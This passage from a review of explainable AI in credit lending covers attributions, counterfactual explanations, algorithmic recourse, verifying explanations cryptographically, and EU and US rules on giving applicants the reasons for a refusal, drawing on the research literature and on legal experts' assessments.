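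A few false answers can make a large difference. Suppose an auditor submits 500 cases from each of two groups, and the model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. If the company falsely reports 25 refusals in the second group as approvals, it halves the gap. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) finds that the chance of catching such a company depends on how many answers it changes and how many the auditor can verify. If it changes m of n answers and the auditor verifies k at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

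1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. In this example, verifying 50 answers exposes the company with a probability of about 73%, and verifying 200 with one of over 99%.

Refused applicants could also pool their letters and look for contradictions, but this works badly for models with many features. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that even basic consistency checks can require an impractically large number of queries. A local explanation applies only to cases close to one person's, so if nobody else in the pool is close enough, no other letter can contradict it.

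### Proof without revealing the model

Cryptography can let an applicant check an explanation while the model stays secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that binds it to one model without revealing the model's parameters. The company then sends each applicant the result, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the company computed the explanation from the committed model by the agreed procedure, but discloses nothing else about the model. If the company uses a different model or departs from the procedure, the proof fails when the applicant's software checks it.

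The system computes LIME explanations, which depend on random draws. A dishonest company could repeat the draws until it liked the explanation. To prevent this, the system derives the random numbers from one value that the company fixes in advance and another that the applicant supplies.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets, two of them about credit. With small neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. A lender could accept that delay for a loan decision. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, whereas Lundberg and colleagues timed their SHAP algorithm on a model with 1,000 trees. Larger models would probably need much more computing time.

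The proof also can't show that the company didn't design its model to mislead. If a company commits to a model like Slack and colleagues', which behaves well on artificial cases, the misleading explanation will pass the check. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model. That would expose edited parameters, but a company could still train many models honestly and commit to the most convenient one.

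ExpProof does not cover SHAP. *ZK-Value* (2026) provides zero-knowledge proofs for Shapley scores, but its scores measure the worth of training records, not the influence of features on a decision. A system for SHAP would also have to commit the lender to its background data. Otherwise the lender could choose background data that produced a convenient attribution and still give a valid proof.

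## Can a refused person act on an attribution?

A refused applicant can contest the decision or seek recourse, which means changing something in her life and applying again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting, which aims to change a past decision, from recourse, which aims to change a future one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) says they start from opposite assumptions. An applicant who contests a refusal believes that she would have repaid the loan, while one who seeks recourse accepts that the model judged her correctly and wants to become a better risk.

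### What EU law requires

EU law protects the right to contest a decision, through Article 22 of the GDPR and the review offered under the Consumer Credit Directive. But neither these laws nor the AI Act requires a lender to tell applicants how to succeed next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note that the GDPR does not directly address explanations as a guide to changing future decisions, though they cite guidelines in which the European data protection authorities suggest giving insurance customers tips on lowering their premiums.

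In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice accepted that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This isn't a right to recourse, because the explanation could describe a change the person can't make, such as "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger." An explanation that gives good advice, such as "earn €5,000 more", may also leave out that the applicant's age lowered her score.

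### The average and the pass mark

Suppose a lender calculates

Score = 2 × income (in €10,000) + years at address

and approves anyone who scores at least 12. The average applicant earns €40,000, has lived at the same address for five years and scores 13. Our applicant also earns €40,000 but moved three years ago, so she scores 11. In a weighted sum like this, each attribution is the weight times the distance from the average:

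Income: 2 × (4 − 4) = 0

Years at address: 1 × (3 − 5) = −2

An extra €5,000 of income would raise her score to 2 × 4.5 + 3 = 12 and get her the loan, but she would probably conclude that her income had nothing to do with the refusal. The −2 could also mislead her into thinking that she needs two more years at her address, when one would be enough.

Both attributions are correct, but they compare her with the average applicant, and what she would have to change to be approved depends on the pass mark. The table shows what happens if the lender changes either the average applicant used for comparison or the pass mark and keeps the other fixed.

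| Change | Attributions for income and years | Extra income she needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and −2 | €5,000 |
| Average income is €50,000 | −2 and −2 | €5,000 |
| Pass mark is 13 | 0 and −2 | €10,000 |

If the pass mark were 14, the lender would refuse even the average applicant. Both of her attributions are zero, so they would give her no reason for the refusal.

The lender could solve the problem here by disclosing the two weights and the pass mark, so the applicant could work out her options herself. If the model had many interacting features, she would need someone to run it for her.

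### How often the listed reasons lead nowhere

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested how often this happens on three public lending datasets. The datasets cover 5,842 people with home-equity credit lines, 1,000 German borrowers and 120,268 people from Give Me Some Credit. For each person a model refused, they listed the four features with the largest SHAP values, matching the number of reasons an American regulator recommends. They then tried every change to one feature at a time, except changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

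The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of these changes that lead to approval. In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so having a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0.

The table gives shares of all refused people, for logistic regression (LR) and boosted trees (XGB).

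| Data and model | No change would help | One feature would be enough | SHAP's list named such a feature | Same, after removing unchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, LR | 22.2% | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Home equity, XGB | 53.1% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| German, LR | 7.4% | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| German, XGB | 11.8% | 68.2% | 0.9% | 32.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit, LR | 15.6% | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
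| Give Me Some Credit, XGB | 11.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

Depending on the data and model, between 43% and 100% of refused people received four reasons, none of which could have got them the loan on its own. In the German results, which are the worst, about seven in ten people could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP's list included that feature for almost none of them. Deleting unchangeable features such as age from the list helped, but the list still omitted the feature for more than half of those people.

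The test is strict because a list passes only if changing a single listed feature would have been enough. With logistic regression, 36.8% of the people refused home-equity credit could succeed only by changing at least two features. But the test also generously assumes that anyone can double their income, so the real number of people with a way forward is probably lower.

Even knowing the right feature may not help a person who doesn't know which way to change it and by how much. In a more detailed version of the Give Me Some Credit data, one person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another person earned 4,100 a month and could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the lists contained any feature that could lead to approval when changed on its own, continued to do so beyond some threshold, and had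 to move in the direction most people would expect.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing the most responsive features instead. If no change could help a person, they would withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. A European lender could not withhold it, because the right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether the applicant has a way to succeed. The proposal would also remove "age" from every list, even for applicants who suspect discrimination.

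### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. They and Russell later proposed that companies should explain decisions anyway, for example by telling an applicant that he was refused a loan because his income was £30,000 and that he would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. Such a counterfactual explanation keeps all the other data constant, and the applicant doesn't need to know how the model works.

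Software searches for an altered person x′ who is close to the real person x but gets the desired result. It does so by making this total as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − desired score)² + d(x, x′)

The factor λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the desired score. Wachter and colleagues calculate the distance d by dividing the change in each feature by how much people typically differ on that feature, then adding up the results. This makes changes in different units comparable and tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features.

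The counterfactual an applicant receives can depend on how the software measures distance. Our applicant would be approved with either €5,000 more income or one more year at her address. Suppose incomes typically differ by €10,000 and years at address by three. The extra income is then a distance of 0.5 and the extra year a distance of 0.33, so the software selects the extra year. If years at address typically differed by only one, the extra year would be a distance of 1 and the software would select the pay rise. Both counterfactuals are true, so a lender that sends only one is choosing which she sees, much as it chooses a comparison group when it computes attributions. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals.

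They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a poorly chosen distance measure, the counterfactuals set one student's race to 0.3, although the data contained only 0 and 1, and raised a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. A better measure produced sensible exam scores. For both Black students in the example, however, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it is strong evidence that the model uses race, and a student could contest the prediction on that ground.

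### Changes that a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wanted answers that people could follow, so they allow changes only to "actionable" features, such as income but not age. Some features can move in only one direction. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose it. The software looks for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a) such that f(x + a) is an approval and a is feasible

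For models that are weighted sums, one method finds the easiest feasible change that would reverse a refusal, or proves that none exists. In tests, it did this within a tenth of a second. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove that no feasible change exists, because it can miss one.

The result can be a list of options. A hypothetical applicant could reduce her credit cards from five to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account, whichever suits her.

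Ustun and colleagues also show that readable models don't guarantee recourse. A points table that anyone can check may still deduct so many points for age that some people can never pass. Raising the pass mark can have the same effect. A lender that replaces a black box with a readable model therefore explains its decisions better but doesn't necessarily improve an applicant's chances of approval.

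It is hard to measure how difficult a change would be for a particular person. Ustun and colleagues use percentiles, so a change counts as more difficult if it moves a person past more of the population. This is reasonable on average, but one applicant may be able to raise her income by €5,000 by talking to her employer once, while another who cares for a relative may find it impossible.

### When one change causes another

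A counterfactual holds all the other features constant, but in practice changing one feature may change others. If our applicant finds a job that pays €45,000 in another city, she has to move, so her years at address fall to zero and her score falls to 9. She followed the advice but is now further from the loan than before, and would need to earn €60,000 to get it.

The side effects of a change can also help the applicant. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves the loan if salary + 5 × balance reaches $225,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual, the person would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this example save 30% of any extra salary, a rise to $85,000 also lifts the balance to $28,000, which is enough for approval.

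Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the intervention (an action together with everything it causes) that takes the least effort. They prove that carrying out a counterfactual guarantees the promised result in general only if no other feature depends on the ones the person changes. On German credit data, they compared the two approaches for 50 refused people. The actions taken from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort for logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. One man could have waited six years, as the counterfactual suggested, or waited one year and borrowed $800 less. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on causal relationships they estimated from the data with simple linear equations.

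A lender seldom knows what causes what in its customers' lives. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also cites a method that makes recourse likely to succeed when only the direction of causation is known.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out how a change in one feature can cause changes in others. They had in mind a person checking her data for mistakes, and correcting a wrong income entry does not change her address. Changing one feature at a time is therefore the right way to test a disputed entry, but it can be the wrong way to plan a career, since actually earning more may lead her to move.

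### Why the advice sometimes has to jump

A counterfactual can itself be written as a list of numbers, one per feature, that state how much to change. One might hope to design an attribution that always points towards a better result and also stays nearly the same for people who are nearly the same. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this is impossible for some models. They use two definitions:

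- An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a successful change whenever the person can reach one. The person can move only a limited distance δ. If several directions work, any of them will do.
- An attribution is robust if it varies continuously, so that a tiny difference between two people cannot cause a sudden jump in their explanations.

The theorem is that, for practically any definition of success that depends on the model's output before and after the change, some continuous model has no attribution with both properties.

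The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose each person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Anyone below −0.75 can succeed only by moving down, so their attribution must be negative. Anyone above 0.75 can succeed only by moving up, so their attribution must be positive. Between these points, both directions work. A continuous attribution that starts negative and ends positive must equal zero somewhere in between, and a person at that point gets no direction even though either one would work. An attribution that skips zero must jump from negative to positive, so two almost identical people receive opposite advice. The full proof places a similar function along a line through the feature space.

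The theorem also applies to counterfactuals. They always point to a successful change if one is within reach, so they cannot also be robust. Fokkema and colleagues would accept this, since the purpose is to provide recourse. They also suggest giving people all their options instead of one, because the set of options can change gradually even where the best single option changes abruptly.

The conflict disappears for some models, for example when the goal is approval, people can change every feature, and anyone whose features fall between those of two approved applicants would also be approved. The lender's formula meets the last condition. If our applicant could change both features freely, her shortest route to approval would be €4,000 more income and about ten more weeks at her address, and similar applicants would get similar advice. SHAP doesn't give this advice, because its values of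 0 for income and −2 for time at address don't show that more income would help, even though a stable and useful attribution exists in this case.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested SHAP, LIME and gradient-based software on a program that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Van Erven knew this problem from trying to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. For one rejected photo, the methods gave practically every pixel the same value. Making the whole picture lighter or darker would not have changed the contrast, but a darker background would have got the photo accepted.

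### Advice that expires

By the time our applicant has found a better-paid job, the lender may have replaced its model. Researchers have proposed robust recourse, which recommends the easiest change that most of the likely future models would also approve. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this puts the burden of the lender's model changes on the applicant. In a study of 39 data sets, they found that more robust advice is harder to follow and pushes people towards the typical profile of the approved majority, which harms underrepresented groups most. They want lenders to share the burden. When a lender replaces its model, several candidates are usually about equally accurate, and it can pick one that approves applicants who followed its earlier advice.

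Wachter and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy, a contract in which the lender promises to approve the applicant if she meets the stated conditions within a set time. She could then rely on those conditions even if the lender replaced its model. The lender would bear the risk that the new model rates her as likely to default.

The pass mark can also move while the model stays the same. If a lender can fund only a fixed number of loans and many applicants follow its advice, competition raises the pass mark. If it rises to 13, the extra €5,000 is no longer enough for our applicant. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes choosing both who receives advice and what score each person should aim for. Individual targets can keep more of the advice valid, but they make it harder to follow. Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic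 Recourse*, design advice to stay valid for a set period while the pool of applicants changes.

Good advice should also make the person a better borrower. Staying at the same address for another year raises our applicant's score whether or not it makes her more likely to repay. If many people follow advice like this, the score predicts repayment less well and the lender has to redesign the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes the result as "moving goalposts" and argues for recommending changes that improve the true outcome as well as the prediction. Lenders also have a reason to recommend such changes, since they help keep the score accurate.

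### Manipulation and disclosure

A dishonest company can manipulate counterfactuals as well as attributions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that seemed to offer men and women equally easy recourse. But if the company slightly changed the men's data before the search, such as by altering their age by half a year, the software found them much easier recourse. On data about loans and violent crime, the changes required of the favoured group became 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models were no less accurate than models trained without the manipulation.

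The trick exploits software that improves its answer in small steps and stops when no further step helps. Such a search can settle on a difficult change when an easier one exists, and the company can shape the model so that this happens to one group and not the other. Slack and colleagues found that starting the search at slightly random points, allowing fewer features to change and using simpler models each made the manipulation harder. A search guaranteed to find the easiest change, like the one by Ustun and colleagues, doesn't have this weakness. An auditor could also compare the data the company fed into the search with the applicants' files.

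Companies worry more about what counterfactuals reveal. Wachter and colleagues consider the risk to trade secrets small, provided that the law limits how many counterfactuals a company must supply. For simple models, the limit would have to be very low. From the two counterfactuals in "€5,000 more or one more year", our applicant can work out that €10,000 of income counts as much as two years and where the boundary between approval and refusal lies, which is the lender's entire rule. For a weighted sum of twenty features, she would need twenty counterfactuals. Counterfactuals reveal much less about models with many interactions, so the lenders with the most complicated models have the weakest case for refusing to provide them.

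### What a person needs to contest a decision

An attribution can show an applicant where to look for mistakes. "Years at address −2" may prompt our applicant to check that entry, and if she has really lived there for four years, the correction brings her to 12. But suppose instead that her income was recorded as €40,000 when it is €45,000. Correcting that would also get her the loan, but an attribution of 0 gives her no reason to check it. The counterfactual about income would have prompted her to do so.

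A counterfactual can help a refused person find an error in data or calculations only if it is the right one. Huang and Grote call counterfactuals inefficient for this purpose, since the company may send one about a feature that is recorded correctly.

Counterfactuals are also weaker evidence than they look that a decision was wrong. Our applicant might argue that the lender should treat her like someone with €45,000, whom it would approve, because their positions are practically the same. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but perhaps the lender should have refused them both. LIME is even weaker evidence. If it shows that more income implausibly lowers the score, the model is inaccurate somewhere near her data. That is true of most models and doesn't mean that her own refusal was a mistake.

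They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. One is a wrong entry whose correction reverses the result. Another is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. The third is disagreement among equally good models. If the lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, and 30 of them would have approved the applicant, either those 30 or the other 70 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

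Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. The right of access covers the data entries, and the right to express a point of view lets an applicant bring up her new contract. A measure of the disagreement among models is harder to obtain, because only the lender can produce it, and the lender has little reason to volunteer a figure that could lead to complaints.

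Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, as do Freiesleben and colleagues. Our applicant could enter her real income and see the refusal turn into an approval. She could also change only her age to see whether the decision changes, information that a lender with something to hide would never volunteer.

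## What has American credit law shown about attributions as reasons?

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give people reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have published a way to derive those reasons from Shapley values, and the software company Zest AI promotes a similar approach. American practice therefore shows what happens when a lender has to turn an attribution into a few lines of a letter.

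### The duty to give principal reasons

Lenders' duty to give reasons comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes, a lender must state its "principal reasons" when it refuses credit, worsens the terms of an existing account in certain ways or declines to raise a credit limit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a list of up to four key factors. Regulation B sets no hard limit, but Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that lenders keep to four there too.

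Lawmakers wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants where their credit standing fell short. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* adds that the notices help people challenge decisions based on wrong data. For scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to relate only to factors the lender actually scored, and forbids leaving out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved recently.

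The American duty covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it includes refusals decided by a loan officer, but it requires lenders to explain less. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A stated reason such as "length of residence" hardly provides that. Attributions fit the American rule better, since a lender that has to name its principal reasons needs to rank factors by importance, while the Court of Justice left open whether people must be told the weights at all.

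Colorado will add something closer to the European right of access. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes.

### Below whose average?

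The official commentary, first published in 1985, suggests two ways to find the principal reasons with a points table. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

The two averages can produce different letters. Suppose the pass mark is 150 and the lender gives two reasons.

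| Points for | Refused applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Income | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Total | 110 | 145 | 152 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points short on income and 10 short on her payment record, so the letter lists those two reasons. Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 25 points short on her payment record, 12 on length of employment and only 5 on income. The letter then lists her payment record first and length of employment second, and leaves out income, although both versions comply with the commentary.

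Each shortfall is the factor's interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed, using the same people as background data. A lender that followed the commentary was therefore computing feature attributions long before SHAP existed, though Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

When a model's features interact, no factor adds a set number of points to the score, so the lender needs a rule such as Shapley's to work out each factor's contribution. In the Wells Fargo paper, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) compare the refused applicant with a single profile that the model would accept. They say lenders commonly give this profile the best or nearly the best values, and suggest something like the median would be more reasonable. Comparing the applicant with an ideal profile brings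 up shortcomings that most people who got a loan also have.

Nair and colleagues also consider comparing the applicant with the closest accepted profile, which would show her the smallest changes she needs. But that profile would differ from person to person, which a bank may find hard to justify to customers. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which averages over several accepted applicants, warns that attributions can account for the whole gap in scores even when the comparison is inappropriate.

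### From ten features to two reasons

Nair and colleagues demonstrate the remaining steps on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. They train a neural network to predict default from ten features, and their hypothetical lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. The lender compares refused applicants with a profile at the 75th percentile of every feature, which has a predicted risk of 1.6%.

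One applicant has a risk of 85.8% and several overdue accounts. Computed separately, her largest attributions, as shares of the gap, are:

- number of accounts at least 30 days overdue, 31.3%
- amount overdue, 28.9%
- credit age (the time since her first credit product), 26.5%
- number of accounts overdue in the past six months, 16.6%

The percentages for the four reasons add up to more than 100% because other features slightly lowered her risk. A letter with these reasons would list the same problem three times. Splitting one problem into several features can also move it down the list. If three features about late payment had 20% each and credit age had 25%, credit age would come first, although late payment mattered more than twice as much.

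Nair and colleagues therefore group related features and treat each group as one player in Shapley's formula. This also avoids some of the unrealistic combinations that correlated features cause. The table compares each group's attribution with the sum of its features' earlier attributions.

| Group | Separate attributions, added up | Computed as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts and amounts (three features) | 76.9% | 75.7% |
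| Credit age (one feature) | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Balances (two features) | −2.9% | −5.5% |
| Utilisation, or share of accounts more than half used (two features) | −0.4% | −0.3% |

The columns differ because grouping changes how many players share each interaction. Even credit age, which stayed on its own, gained almost four percentage points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* confirms that lenders can't in general get a group's value by adding up TreeSHAP's feature values, so they have to calculate it separately.

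Grouping features also hides which one caused the problem. As the same paper points out, a large attribution for revolving credit, such as credit cards, could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant can pay off a balance, but only the card company can raise a limit. The lender still has to decide which of the three to name as the reason.

The lender then ranks the groups and shortens the list, leaving out the numbers. Another applicant in the example has a risk of 29.4%. Credit age accounts for 59.4% of the gap, recent credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see her credit record) for 36.2%, balances for 3.9% and utilisation for 0.5%. Nair and colleagues would give her the top two as reasons. A bank that always gave four reasons would also name utilisation, which made almost no difference. Neither list would show her how much each reason mattered, and the applicant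 with overdue accounts would not learn that her balances had counted in her favour.

The ranking can also point an applicant who only just failed to the wrong factor. Attributions in this example are in log-odds, and on that scale the applicant at 29.4% had to close only about 7% of the gap to reach the 25% limit. Having fewer inquiries would probably have been enough, but her letter would list credit age first, which she can improve only by waiting.

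### Set phrases and the two circulars

The lender also has to put the reasons into words. Regulation B includes a sample form with 23 reasons and one open-ended line, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The listed reasons include "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender can program its software to match each feature to one of these reasons, but a model may use features that none of them describes.

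In a September 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, stated that lenders may not rely on the checklist if its reasons don't specifically and accurately indicate the principal reasons for their decision. They also may not use vague reasons that obscure the real ones (CFPB, 2023). BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* relates one of the circular's examples, in which an algorithm turns an applicant down because of her profession and "insufficient projected income" is probably not a specific enough reason. Even if an attribution had correctly identified her profession, translating it into that phrase would have hidden it from her.

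An earlier circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), states that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a summary by the law firm Cooley, concludes that a lender can't defend itself by saying it doesn't understand its own methods. The Court of Justice similarly refused to accept complexity as an excuse in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

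Neither circular is in force today, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) says that the bureau is cutting back enforcement and will issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and makes no specific objection to either circular.

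The duty that the circulars interpreted remains. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statutes, Regulation B or its official commentary, and that courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive. A lender that sends vague reasons therefore still risks breaking the law, but it faces less risk of enforcement by the CFPB. State authorities and other federal agencies can also enforce consumer credit law, as the CFPB noted when it withdrew the guidance.

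The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in effect since 21 July, amends Regulation B's rules on disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. It does not address reasons for refusal, but it may reduce what applicants can do with them. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking criterion harms one group more than others, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* confirms that the rule expressly removes it as a ground for claims. An applicant who learns that her district counted against her, and suspects that it is a proxy for ethnicity, can no longer rely on Regulation B to challenge its effects. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

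### What a short list assumes

Even an accurate and specific list of reasons leaves out most of the model. Barocas and colleagues argue that such lists help people only under assumptions that lenders rarely justify. They apply this criticism to both principal reasons and counterfactual explanations, since each includes only a few features.

An applicant's efforts to raise her score can fail because of a feature the lender didn't disclose. If her letter names only income and debt, she may take a better-paid job without knowing that the model also gives points for long employment and that the move could lower her score.

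The letter may also not show whether a value was too high or too low. In an example by Barocas and colleagues, a model favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone with six years who reads "length of employment" will naturally assume it was too short.

Lenders also decide what interest rate to charge, so there is more than one result to explain. The obstacles to getting any loan may differ from those to getting a cheap one. A lender could explain how to qualify for its most profitable rate, and the applicant might not know that a better rate was possible. Barocas and colleagues see this as part of a wider problem, in which a law meant to give applicants some power also lets lenders choose what applicants learn.

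They also object that lenders have to put features such as income and length of employment on a common scale before comparing them. This affects counterfactuals more than attributions, because Shapley values and the shortfalls described in the official commentary are already in units of the score.

Barocas and colleagues don't conclude that counterfactuals are better. Principal reasons show what counted most heavily against a person, including things she can't change. A counterfactual may lead her to believe she controlled the outcome when the decision depended mostly on a characteristic such as race. That is a strong argument for keeping principal reasons under a law against discrimination.

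### How lenders and vendors defend their methods

Nair and colleagues address the problem of direction, though without referring to Barocas and colleagues. They want every credit model to be consistent with what experts know about risk, so that, for example, more overdue accounts can never lower the predicted risk. Their constrained network was no less accurate than an unconstrained one. On new cases, it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, against 78.7% for the unconstrained network. The data were simulated, so real lenders would have to check this on their own customers. The constraint also covered only six of the ten features, excluding balances and utilisation.

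Nair and colleagues also object to models whose output changes in steps, including boosted trees and scorecards that sort values into bands. Such a model can assign clearly different risks to two nearly identical applicants on either side of a step, and they think nobody can justify that difference to the one who is refused. Their objection is too strong for a published points table, where the applicant can at least see the step and how close she came to it. It is more convincing for a large collection of trees whose steps no one can see.

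Zest AI defended Shapley-based reasons in an opinion article in American Banker. It argued that rival methods change the data and so explain situations that would never occur, whereas Shapley's approach accounts for interactions between features and identifies the principal reasons "each time". The point about interactions is sound, but interventional Shapley values also rely on artificial combinations of features, so the first criticism applies to them too. Nor can any method identify the principal reasons each time, because the official commentary allows two comparison groups that produce different reasons.

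Lenders need independent tests of such claims. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, carried one out with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. Its *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler, and several open-source tools. A shorter paper of the same title, drawn from the study, treats transparency in lending mainly as a means to other goals, such as preventing discrimination and empowering consumers. It found that automated tools that search a range of models for less discriminatory alternatives can improve fairness. That result supports testing models before lenders use them, but it doesn't validate the reasons lenders give in letters to refused applicants.

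## Do lawyers and affected people find attributions adequate?

Researchers rarely test explanations on the people who must judge or use them. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) cite a survey that found user studies for only about 20% of explanation methods. For their own study, they asked legal experts whether SHAP and two rival methods would meet the GDPR's requirements.

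### Legal experts on a refused loan

State and colleagues contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and six gave interviews of about half an hour. Most were academics.

The experts took the role of in-house legal adviser at a bank that refuses credit to anyone whose predicted risk is 0.5 or higher. The bank's model, a random forest trained on credit records from southern Germany, classified about 82% of test cases correctly. The experts assessed explanations meant for an ordinary customer and assumed that the bank was telling the truth.

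All the experts saw global SHAP, a chart of average attributions across all customers. Each also saw two of three local explanations. Local SHAP consisted of two charts of one customer's attributions. DiCE, a counterfactual method, showed two versions of the customer, altered so that each would have got the loan. LORE gave one if-then rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval. The table summarises the experts' answers.

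| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly split | No or undecided | Views varied |

The experts objected that global SHAP contained nothing about the customer's own case. One also suspected the chart was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings to a current account would improve the chances of approval.

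Comments on local SHAP ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Some experts wanted more information about the individual features, and two thought the charts might mislead people. Another expert saw a practical use for the charts because a customer would at least know where to inquire further. State and colleagues conclude that local SHAP's charts were too complex and that the method left out information about the features that decided the case.

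One expert thought DiCE would please customers by telling them how to improve their creditworthiness, but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination.

State and colleagues recommend combining global and local explanations and adding a plain text that gives the reasons for the decision. Support for the combination is weak, since only two interviewees argued for it and the questionnaire answers mostly favoured local explanations over global ones. Support for text was broader, as the interviewees mostly preferred text combined with charts, and one expert usually understood writing better than charts.

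The experts' answers hardly changed when the model had refused a customer by mistake. One expert said they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the outcome. This fits the law, which gives people a right to an explanation whether or not the decision was correct.

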